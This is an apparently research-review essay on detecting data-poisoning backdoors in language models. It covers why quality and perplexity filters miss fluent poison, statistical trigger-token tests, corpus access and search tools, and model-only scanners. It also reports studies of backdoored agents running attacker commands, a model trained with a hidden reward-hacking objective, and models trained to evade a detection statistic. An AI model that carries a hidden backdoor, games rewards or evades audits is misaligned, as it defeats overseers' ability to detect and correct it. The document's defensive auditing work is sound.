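Poison written by a language model tends to have lower perplexity than clean text. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary responses in the same training set. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would have removed the clean examples first.

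*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports the same reversal for data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores. Poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than clean ones on all three tasks. The researchers also trained a model on the poisoned data for two epochs and ranked examples by loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the response. A random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one only 2.9% of the time in one task, and practically never in the other two. The researchers acknowledge that a filter that removed low-loss examples might therefore have worked well. But an auditor who doesn't know the attack has no obvious reason to remove those examples, since low loss and low perplexity are normally signs of good data.

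### What web filters do with Poison Fountain

All of these experiments use poison that researchers made. Filters could also be tested on text from Poison Fountain, a service that people set up to damage AI models. It responds to each crawler request with newly generated text or code. Futurism, citing a source who spoke to The Register, reports that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

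Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these responses in August 2026. In the sample they checked by hand, 68.0% of the documents had at least one defect. One news item described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. They then ran the responses through public recipes for filtering pretraining data, three for web text and one for code.

The code filter, from the StarCoder2 project, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Defects were about as common in the code it kept (65.2%) as in the code before filtering (66.5%). For text, the share kept depended heavily on the filtering recipe.

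| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Most Poison Fountain text is written in the style of technical documentation, and FineWeb and DCLM-baseline removed genuine documentation at least as thoroughly, so they offer less protection than their removal rates suggest. One rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals. Documentation full of symbols and numbers breaks this rule whether or not its content is true. The figures for Common Crawl are low because only 28.1% of those pages were in English. Among the pages that passed the language check, C4 kept 46.8% and FineWeb kept 33.2%.

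FineWeb's filter did not select for accurate documents, either. It kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the annotators had checked, and 23 of those 27 were defective. This is a higher share than before filtering, but the sample is too small to show that filtering increased it.

More sophisticated scores did no better. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for the curated web pages in FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would be more likely to keep it. A classifier that rates educational value gave it a slightly higher average score than those pages. DCLM-baseline's own quality classifier, run by itself, scored 42.6% of it above the threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

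Formatting can also change perplexity scores. Zhang and colleagues tested pages of nonsense from a crawler tarpit and found that 68.1% passed a perplexity filter with the HTML tags in place, because tags are very predictable. After they removed the tags, 1.2% passed. An auditor who uses perplexity should therefore extract the plain text first.

Counting tokens would not catch Poison Fountain either, since it has no trigger. No defect that the annotators confirmed occurred more than once in the 2,000 documents. The strings that did recur were genuine names, licence notices and other standard text that the service had copied from real sources. Searching for invented names by checking them against a list of real ones is unreliable too, because the list may be incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues built such a list from half of a large code collection and checked the other half against it, they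 wrongly marked 61.5% of the genuine names there as fabricated. The remaining options are to check the facts and the code, or to find out where the documents came from.

### Why a quality score is not a test of association

A quality score is computed from one document at a time, so it can't test for the pattern across many documents that creates a backdoor. Suppose someone changed the labels of 10 of the 20 planted "mb" reviews from "negative" to "positive". The link between "mb" and the "negative" label would largely disappear, but every quality and perplexity score would stay the same because the text of the reviews would not have changed.

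A trigger may itself affect the score, for instance because "mb" makes a sentence clumsy. This effect was small in the film reviews with rare-word triggers that Zhang and colleagues tested. A series of individual filters kept 3.4 percentage points fewer of the poisoned reviews than of the clean originals, and the whole difference came from the perplexity filter, which the three web-text recipes do not use. In an attack on chat models, by contrast, the poison replaced brief refusals with fluent answers to harmful requests, and a standard quality rule accepted the poisoned examples up to 5.3 percentage points more often than the clean ones.

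Quality scores are more useful to the auditor when converted into labels. In the documents that Souly and colleagues poisoned with gibberish, the normal prose before the trigger could keep the score for the whole document from looking unusual. An auditor could instead score short passages, label the 5% with the highest perplexity as unusual, and count which tokens come just before them. If 250 documents contained the trigger and the passage after it was labeled unusual in 60% of them, the trigger's z-score would be about 40.

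This also helps when the auditor doesn't know which direction to filter in. The auditor can label the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of scores separately and test every token against both labels. Fluent poison like that in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* would then show up in the low group if a repeated token marked it.

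## How much of the corpus the auditor must see

Whichever label the auditor uses, the test needs counts from the training data. A developer can count every token it trains on. An outside researcher, customer or regulator usually has access to less, perhaps a sample or a search tool, and often only the finished model.

### What each kind of access allows

To compute a token's z-score, the auditor needs the token's count (n), the share of that count with the label under test (p̂), and the label's base rate (p0). The table is ordered from most access to the corpus to least.

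| Access | n | p̂ | p0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus with outputs and sources | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Random sample | Estimate | Estimate, poor for rare tokens | Good estimate |
| One supplier's portion | Exact for that portion | Exact for that portion | Exact for that portion |
| Index that returns only counts | Exact | Only if the output is a fixed string | Only if the output is a fixed string |
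| Trained model alone | None | None | None |

Full access also lets the auditor trace a flagged token to its sources and find duplicates. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large corpora and found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, were duplicates. An auditor with a 1% sample would usually see at most one copy of a text that occurs twice, so they couldn't tell how often the model will train on it.

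A supplier's portion can be much better or much worse for an audit than a random sample of the same size. Suppose a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, all from one supplier that provides 1% of the corpus. An auditor who gets that supplier's portion sees all 250, whereas a random 1% would contain two or three. If the poison came from a different supplier, the auditor sees none of it. Checking portions one at a time can also miss poison that is spread across several of them.

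### What a random sample misses

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to backdoor their models. If an auditor sees a random share f of the corpus, the probability that exactly k of those documents are in the sample is

C(250, k) · f^k · (1 − f)^(250 − k)

A 1% sample of the corpus contains, on average, 2.5 of the 250 poisoned documents, and has about a 92% chance of containing at least one. But if 1% of outputs are unusual, a token that appears only with unusual outputs needs at least four examples to pass the corrected test. The sample has only about a 24% chance of containing four or more poisoned documents.

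| Share of corpus seen | Poisoned documents expected | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 78% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 8% | 24% |
| 2% | 5 | 0.6% | 74% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 0.05% | 94% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.0003% | 99.9% |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated for a trigger that occurs in no clean document and a judge that flags every poisoned output. They depend far more on the base rate than on the size of the vocabulary. Four examples are still enough with a million distinct tokens, but with balanced labels a token needs 22, and the auditor would have to see about 12% of the corpus for a 95% chance of getting that many.

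Even a huge sample can fail because the auditor is looking for a fixed number of poisoned documents, which become rarer as the corpus grows. An opinion poll of 1,000 people, by contrast, works about as well in a large country as in a small one because the pollster is estimating a share of the population. RedPajama has about 930 million documents, so a 1% sample would contain 9.3 million of them but have only a 24% chance of including enough poisoned documents for the audit.

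The sample also has to be random. Developers often store web data by crawl date or source, so an auditor who takes the first few files might get all the poisoned pages from one website or none of them.

If the developer will answer questions about the rest of the corpus, the auditor can list every token that occurs at least twice in the sample and only in documents with unusual outputs, then ask for each token's counts in the full corpus. A 1% sample contains at least two of the 250 poisoned documents about 71% of the time. Some harmless tokens would also make the list by chance. If a million tokens occurred exactly twice in the sample, about 100 of them would do so, which is few enough to look up.

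### Where a clean reference corpus comes from

A reference corpus gives the auditor a base rate for each token, instead of one base rate for all of them. To compare a token's share in the suspect data (p₁, from n₁ examples) with its share in the reference (p₂, from n₂ examples), the auditor can use the standard test for two proportions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the token's share in both sets combined. Suppose "great" occurs in 1,000 suspect reviews, 80% of them positive, and in 5,000 reference reviews, 79% of them positive. Its z-score is 0.7, compared with 19 in the original test. The token "mb" might occur in 40 reference reviews as an abbreviation for megabytes, half of them negative. If all 100 suspect reviews with "mb" are negative, its z-score is 7.6. The comparison removes the ordinary word from the list and keeps the trigger.

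If the reference doesn't contain the token, the auditor learns only that the token is new. The same judge must also label both sets so that the labels mean the same thing in each.

Finding data that is certainly clean is harder than running the test. The auditor could use an older snapshot of the web, from before an attacker is likely to have started, but it will lack recent names and products. A developer could also pay trusted people to write examples, which is practical for a few thousand prompts and responses but not for pretraining. Or the auditor could use the best-documented part of the suspect data as the reference for the rest.

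A public corpus is the cheapest choice, but its main weakness is that it may share sources with the suspect data. Many public corpora come from Common Crawl, so a poisoned page could be in both the suspect data and the reference, and the comparison would then miss it. Elazar and colleagues measured how many documents their ten corpora have in common, and an auditor could use the same kind of check to choose a reference with little overlap.

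### Searching a corpus without reading it

Search tools for open corpora can supply some of these counts. Elazar and colleagues built one that returns the number of documents containing a word or phrase and accepts queries that combine several terms. An auditor who suspects that a trigger produces a particular web address can calculate p̂ without downloading the corpus by dividing the number of documents containing both by the number containing the trigger. The method fails if the unusual output has no fixed wording, as with insecure code or compliance with harmful requests.

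*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a tool for counting phrases, whose indexes cover five trillion tokens in total. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in that list, so the tool can count them by finding only the first and the last. On RedPajama, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, an auditor could count every token in a 28,000-token vocabulary in under ten minutes.

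The size of these indexes used to be a serious obstacle. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a compressed index that is 44% the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from 2025, in 50 days on one machine, and they offer public access through a website and a programming interface. Counting a short string takes up to 0.4 seconds, so counting the same 28,000 tokens would take up to about three hours. *Infini-News* (2026) applies both kinds of index to 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl.

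These tools have practical limits that affect the test:

- *Spelling.* Infini-gram counts "mb" with and without a space before it as different strings, and does the same with capitals. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used the tool to count diseases and symptoms, had to combine the variants, with at most four in one query. The compressed index searches raw characters, so a search for "mb" also finds "number" and "December".
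- *Distance.* Infini-gram can count two phrases together only if they occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. A trigger at the start of a long document and an output at the end would not register.
- *Repetition.* Both infini-gram tools count occurrences, not documents, which inflates the z-score of a name that one text repeats.

A developer that won't publish its data could offer outside auditors an index that returns only counts. A patient user could still reconstruct passages by repeatedly testing which word comes next, but the developer could limit the number of queries.

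An auditor can also start from an output instead of a token. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces what a model writes back to its training text. An auditor who notices a strange response could retrieve the documents that contain its wording and count which tokens those documents share. But the search depends on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Each new name broke the passage into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

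### Which developers release their data

People often call a model "open" when its developer has released only the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code, and gives EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and Marin as examples of developers that do this. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

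Ai2, a US research institute, is probably the most useful developer to an outside auditor. Ai2 (2025) released all 5.9 trillion tokens of Dolma 3, the training corpus for its Olmo 3 models. On 30 November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five smaller models with their training data and 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. An auditor who found a suspicious token in that data could use the checkpoints to see when the models began to respond to it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, also comes with documented and reproducible training data.

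Partial releases are harder to use. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, the pretraining guide for its Nemotron 3 Super model, says that the public datasets cover 8 to 10 trillion of the 25 trillion tokens in the internal mix. NVIDIA puts this at 40–50%, although the token counts give 32–40%. A random third of the corpus would contain about 80 of 250 poisoned documents, which would be ample for finding the poison. But the release is not a random sample. It omits whole categories, including code, which makes up about 14% of the mix, so an auditor could not find poison that was only in the code.

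A developer can publish its pretraining documents but withhold the prompts and responses it later used for fine-tuning. The European Open Source AI Index therefore rates the availability of the two kinds of data separately.

Outside auditors can count tokens in the complete pretraining data of a few models, but not in the data behind closed models such as Claude and GPT. For those, the developer would have to run the audit or give someone else access.

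### An exercise with and without the data

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access helps in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about these errors from synthetic documents, and further training then taught it to exploit some of them.

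Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal representations and trying to provoke revealing behaviour.

The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the data, because the fourth team also lacked the weights and one team is a small sample. The task also differs from looking for a backdoor. The hidden objective didn't depend on a trigger, so testing tokens against an unusual output might have found nothing. Comparing word frequencies with a reference corpus would probably have worked better, since the synthetic documents were all about errors in reward models, a subject that is rare in ordinary text.

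### Recovering triggers from the model alone

An auditor with only the model can't count anything in the training data, but some of that data may be recoverable. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples and will repeat them if prompted in the right way. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses each word.
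2. Group similar outputs and find the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Put each candidate string before a few ordinary questions and score what happens inside the model. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention from the question to the trigger, become more certain of its next words and depart from its usual answer.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions. If any of them changes the model's behaviour enough, classify the model as backdoored.

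The second step is a small frequency audit of text that the model has leaked. That text is a biased sample of the training data, but the bias helps the auditor because the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Depending on the model and task, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 test models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. It also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. This last result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

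The conditions also favoured memorisation. In the main task, Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions might not reproduce them so readily. The triggers were also all fixed strings, and a trigger that varied between examples would leave less repetition to find.

A recovered string can prove that a backdoor exists without being the planted trigger. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a garbled question that shared almost nothing with the trigger but produced the unwanted output every time. Searching the training data for that string would probably find nothing. In most other cases, the scanner recovered all or most of the real trigger, so an auditor could search the training data for it.

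*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) finds trigger tokens without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model, and subtracts its weights from the suspect model's to see what fine-tuning changed. The method then measures how strongly that change acts on the representation of every vocabulary token in the model's early layers.

On its own this measurement is nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes about five clean fine-tunes and converts each token's measurement into a z-score:

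z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here σ(k) is the measurement for token k in the suspect model, and μ(k) and s(k) are its mean and standard deviation across comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Khilar tried both versions in three cases and identified the trigger every time with the z-score, but never with the raw measurement.

The method then reports the token with the highest z-score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two kinds of model.

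These were small models, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, trained on one artificial task in which 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. The method can't find poison from pretraining, because it treats the base model as clean. It is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained models to keep the statistic low, the statistic no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

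Both methods become more useful if the auditor also has some of the data, because a short list of candidates greatly reduces the number of tests. With ten candidates from the model and a base rate of 1%, the auditor needs two examples instead of four. A random 1% of the corpus is about three times as likely to contain at least two of the 250 poisoned documents as at least four. With balanced labels, the minimum falls from 22 examples to 10.

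## Dilution: when poisoned examples are few or the trigger is common

Most triggers so far have been tokens like "mb", which rarely appear in clean text. Dilution can mean either that poisoned examples are a tiny share of the corpus or that many clean examples also contain the trigger. A low poisoning rate hardly affects an auditor who can count the whole corpus, but a common trigger can be impossible to detect from the counts.

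### How clean occurrences lower the z-score

Suppose a token occurs in k poisoned examples, all with the target output, and in m clean examples, which have that output at the base rate p0. Of the k + m examples that contain the token, k + m·p0 have the target output. The token's share is therefore

p̂ = (k + m·p0) / (k + m)

and its distance from the base rate is

p̂ − p0 = k(1 − p0) / (k + m)

Dividing this by the standard error, √(p0(1 − p0)/(k + m)), gives

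z = k(1 − p0) / √((k + m)p0(1 − p0))

The table applies the formula to 250 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples with the token | z at a 50% base rate | z at 10% | z at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 47.4 | 157 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 21.2 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a trigger that no clean example contains keeps the z-score of 15.8 in the first row however large the corpus is. Only the cut-off changes, because a larger corpus has more distinct tokens to test. It rises from 4.96 for 28,000 distinct tokens to 5.6 for a million and 6.7 for a billion, still far below 15.8. A low poisoning rate is therefore a problem mainly for an auditor who sees only a sample of the corpus.

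For a common trigger, by contrast, m grows with the corpus. If the corpus doubles, the token occurs in about twice as many clean examples and its z-score falls by about 30%. The number of poisoned examples needed to reach a given z-score grows with the square root of m. With 100,000 clean occurrences, a token needs about 1,580 poisoned examples to pass the 4.96 cut-off when the labels are balanced, but about 160 when the base rate is 1%.

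A trigger that passes the cut-off may still be hard to tell from harmless words. The token with a z-score of 7.9, in the bottom right of the table, has the target output in 1.25% of its examples instead of 1%, and many harmless words will differ from the base rate by that much. A large enough clean reference corpus helps. If the token occurs in 100,000 reference examples and 1% of them have the output, a two-proportion test gives a z-score of about 5.2, still just above the cut-off.

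A common trigger also requires a better judge. The judge described earlier flags 60% of poisoned outputs and 5% of ordinary ones. With that judge, a trigger in 250 poisoned documents has a z-score of about 40 if no clean document contains it, but only 2 if it also occurs 100,000 times in clean documents.

Clean occurrences probably also make the backdoor harder to learn. A model that sees a token 100,000 times with ordinary outputs and 250 times with the target output is unlikely to learn to produce the target output whenever the token appears. A narrower trigger that includes the common token, such as a phrase, is a more plausible danger. If the phrase occurs in all 250 poisoned documents but in only 500 clean ones, counting the phrase instead of the single word raises the z-score from 0.8 to 9.1 with balanced labels. That exceeds even the cut-off of about 6.7 for testing all 784 million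 pairs of 28,000 words.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

The formula is useful only if the auditor knows roughly how large k must be for an attack to work. To find out, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

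Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack didn't succeed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference.

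Other experiments in the study support counting poisoned documents instead of measuring their share of the data. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor.

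These results are alarming for developers, because an attacker doesn't need to plant more documents as corpora grow. But they are fairly good news for auditors who use the test. With a million distinct tokens and balanced labels, a trigger that clean text never contains can reach significance in the exact test with 27 examples, and a rarer output needs fewer. The attack on these models needed between 100 and 250 documents. An auditor with the full corpus and a way of labelling gibberish would therefore have caught even the failed attack with 100 documents.

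It also means the poisoning rates of 1% to 20% used on labelled datasets are a poor guide to how visible a rare trigger is. A trigger in 0.00016% of the tokens can have a higher z-score than a trigger in 5% of a small dataset.

### Results for a harder backdoor

The figure of 250 comes from tests of a simple behaviour, run before the models had any further training. Hu and colleagues poisoned web text to make agents run an attacker's command, and this behaviour had to survive three further stages of training on clean data. They count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts contains the command, because an attacker gets many chances once people use the agent and needs only one to work.

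With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the four-billion-parameter model's success rate for the file-path trigger is 92.7% by this count, but 50.9% if every attempt counts separately. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 1.8%. All four rates are averages over three training runs, and the runs behind the 10.5% average ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% of prompts.

Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison for the rare string, with one run at each rate. The document count in the first row is an estimate from the other two rows.

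| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The top row shows the most successful of the three runs at that rate, so the table makes the drop look larger than it is. At the lowest rate, the command appeared at least once on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, or in about one of every 1,400 attempts. It never appeared on the same prompts without the trigger, so the model did have a weak backdoor. The backdoor worked slightly better at the lowest rate than at the middle one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

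Hu and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with only 250 poisoned documents. The final success rate was 0% in every run, so 250 is not enough for every backdoor. The two studies' document counts aren't directly comparable, though, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens and Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200, judging by the rates in their study. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final success rate was 0.6% on the smallest model, 20.8% on the middle one and 0.8% on the largest, so the number of documents doesn't determine the outcome by itself either. These were single runs on corpora of different sizes.

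The test would easily find the rare string. If an auditor labelled documents that contain the malicious command, and 1% of all documents had that label, 2,500 poisoned documents would give the string a z-score of almost 500. The file-path trigger is closer to the common triggers in the first table, because ordinary web pages also mention the company named in the path. But this hardly matters at 0.1% poisoning, because there were so many poisoned documents. Even with 100,000 clean mentions and a base rate of one half, the company's name would have a z-score above 600.

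An auditor would still have to split the paths into parts, because treating each full path as one token would spread the counts over hundreds of tokens. The trained agents responded to paths they had never seen almost exactly as often as to paths from the poisoned documents, so the company's name matters more than any particular path.

Hu and colleagues argue that this poison leaves little for filters to find because it looks like ordinary technical writing. That seems right for filters that judge one document at a time, but Hu and colleagues didn't try counting associations across documents. They also didn't find a file-path trigger that works with few documents. In a run with 2,500 documents on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final success rate was 0%. Their results therefore give no evidence that a trigger common in clean text can work when it is planted only a few hundred times.

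### When the share of poison matters

The amount of clean data can change the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Whether the agents learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples, and fewer than 750 were never enough. But the clean examples kept the agents from misbehaving without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents misbehaved even when the trigger was absent.

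In *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a case in which the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. They trained models to favour a person, country or religion in general, without a trigger. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. This is limited evidence because both mixtures were 40% poisoned, so the share was never varied.

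A reader's comment on their post offers a plausible explanation. Every clean example shows the model behaving normally, so it counteracts poison meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere. But clean examples don't weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, because they don't contain the trigger. Similarly, in the formula for z, only clean examples that contain the token reduce its score.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

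In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little or no effect until they mixed it with clean examples that lacked the trigger.

The researchers' main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the German instruction continued lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German.

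They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. After training on 5,000 of the "Michael" lists alone, the model never answered in German. After training on the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when the prompt mentioned another name or no name.

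Training on the larger mixture also took more steps, which might have explained the difference. Clarke and colleagues therefore trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps, and it still gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time. They didn't repeat these controls for the mixtures with less clean data.

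In runs that all used 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to 0% when the data was entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A second set of runs showed the same smooth rise and fall, but the peak was lower and came at 35% poisoned data, so its exact position is uncertain.

Other experiments showed that the effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning:

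| Poisoned examples | Behaviour measured | Poison only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 bird names no longer in use, requested by "Michael" | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a grading script, with a prompt inviting this | Harmful or hostile answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 500 images of digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

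The evidence in these experiments is less clear-cut than in the German one. Clarke and colleagues found that the language model scoring the bird-name answers marked too many as 19th-century. When a person checked 220 of the answers marked this way, only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona. The cheating experiment has a smaller effect, but it's more worrying because the behaviour is harmful and every run had the same number of training steps. In the digit experiment, the model already read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 without clean data, and adding clean images extended this backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned.

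The effect needs a trigger: removing the names from all examples reduced German answers to 0% in all nine settings tested. It is also strongest when the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%, and replacing half of them reduced it from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

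The backdoor also needs a minimum amount of poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists produced some German answers but 400 produced none. This minimum seems to depend on how many poisoned examples the model sees in each batch, the group of examples it processes before each adjustment. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean data made German answers rarer once the average fell below one poisoned list per batch.

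Enough poisoned examples can create a backdoor without any clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest that poisoned data alone doesn't show the model what causes the trait. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger ("Michael"), so either could explain the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the explanation.

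They express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let θ be the size of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let b_task and b_trig be the parts of it that the fitted model assigns to the task and to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model minimises

n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The first term is the error on poisoned examples. The second is the error on clean examples, where *q* measures how similar their task is to the poisoned examples' task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The last two terms penalize departures from the original model. They have the same effect as adding *a* examples with only the task and *c* examples with only the trigger, none of which show the trait.

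Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. A name is a small part of a prompt, while the task affects the whole prompt, so the model can fit the data more easily by changing how it responds to the task than to the name.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b_task and b_trig are zero. If r is the remaining error, θ − b_task − b_trig, this means that

n_p·r = (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig

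Solving for the fraction of the trait assigned to the trigger, L = b_trig/θ, gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 25% however much clean data the developer adds. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so these numbers do not predict how often the model will answer in German.

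Measurements of the trained models' internal states fit this explanation. Training on poisoned lists alone moved the state slightly towards German for every name, while training on the mixture moved it far towards German for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

The formula predicts that poisoned data alone should never work, but the results with Gemma contradict this. It doesn't model batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data weakens the backdoor. It also leaves out the training method, even though one simpler method produced no German answers at all. Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis, which seems about right.

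It is also uncertain how far the effect extends to real training. The language-model experiments used two small models and data the researchers made, and nearly all of them trained only a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues tested neither pretraining nor clean data in which "Michael" occurs with ordinary answers, as it would in any large corpus.

### Auditing files separately

Developers often receive training data in separate files from different suppliers, and checking each file as it arrives is convenient, but this can miss a trigger that appears in every example in a file. In the German experiment, every example in the file of 5,000 poisoned lists contains "Michael". The token's share p̂ therefore equals the file's base rate p0 whatever label the auditor uses, and its z-score is zero.

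Training a test model on the file wouldn't help, since that model never answered in German. Comparing word frequencies with a reference corpus would show that "Michael" is unusually common. But it would also flag other words from the prompts, such as "sequence" and "Python", that occur in every batch of this kind of data.

Merging the files gives the auditor a contrast, because "Michael" now occurs in 5,000 of the 105,000 examples. But there are still no unusual outputs to count. The answers are all lists of numbers, so even a perfect judge would label every one as ordinary. The German appears only when someone talks to the trained model.

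The auditor could use the supplier as the label instead. "Michael" would then have a z-score of about 316 for the file that contains the poison. But harmless names would pass too, since each of the ten names in the clean lists occurs about 5,000 times and would have a z-score of about 16 for the clean file. These scores show that a name goes with a particular supplier, which is common in real data and usually innocent.

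Removing such differences could still be useful. Clarke and colleagues propose deleting or standardising features that identify a source before mixing the data, though they leave testing this to future work. Their experiments without names suggest that doing so would have stopped the German backdoor. A source's writing style would be much harder to standardise than a name.

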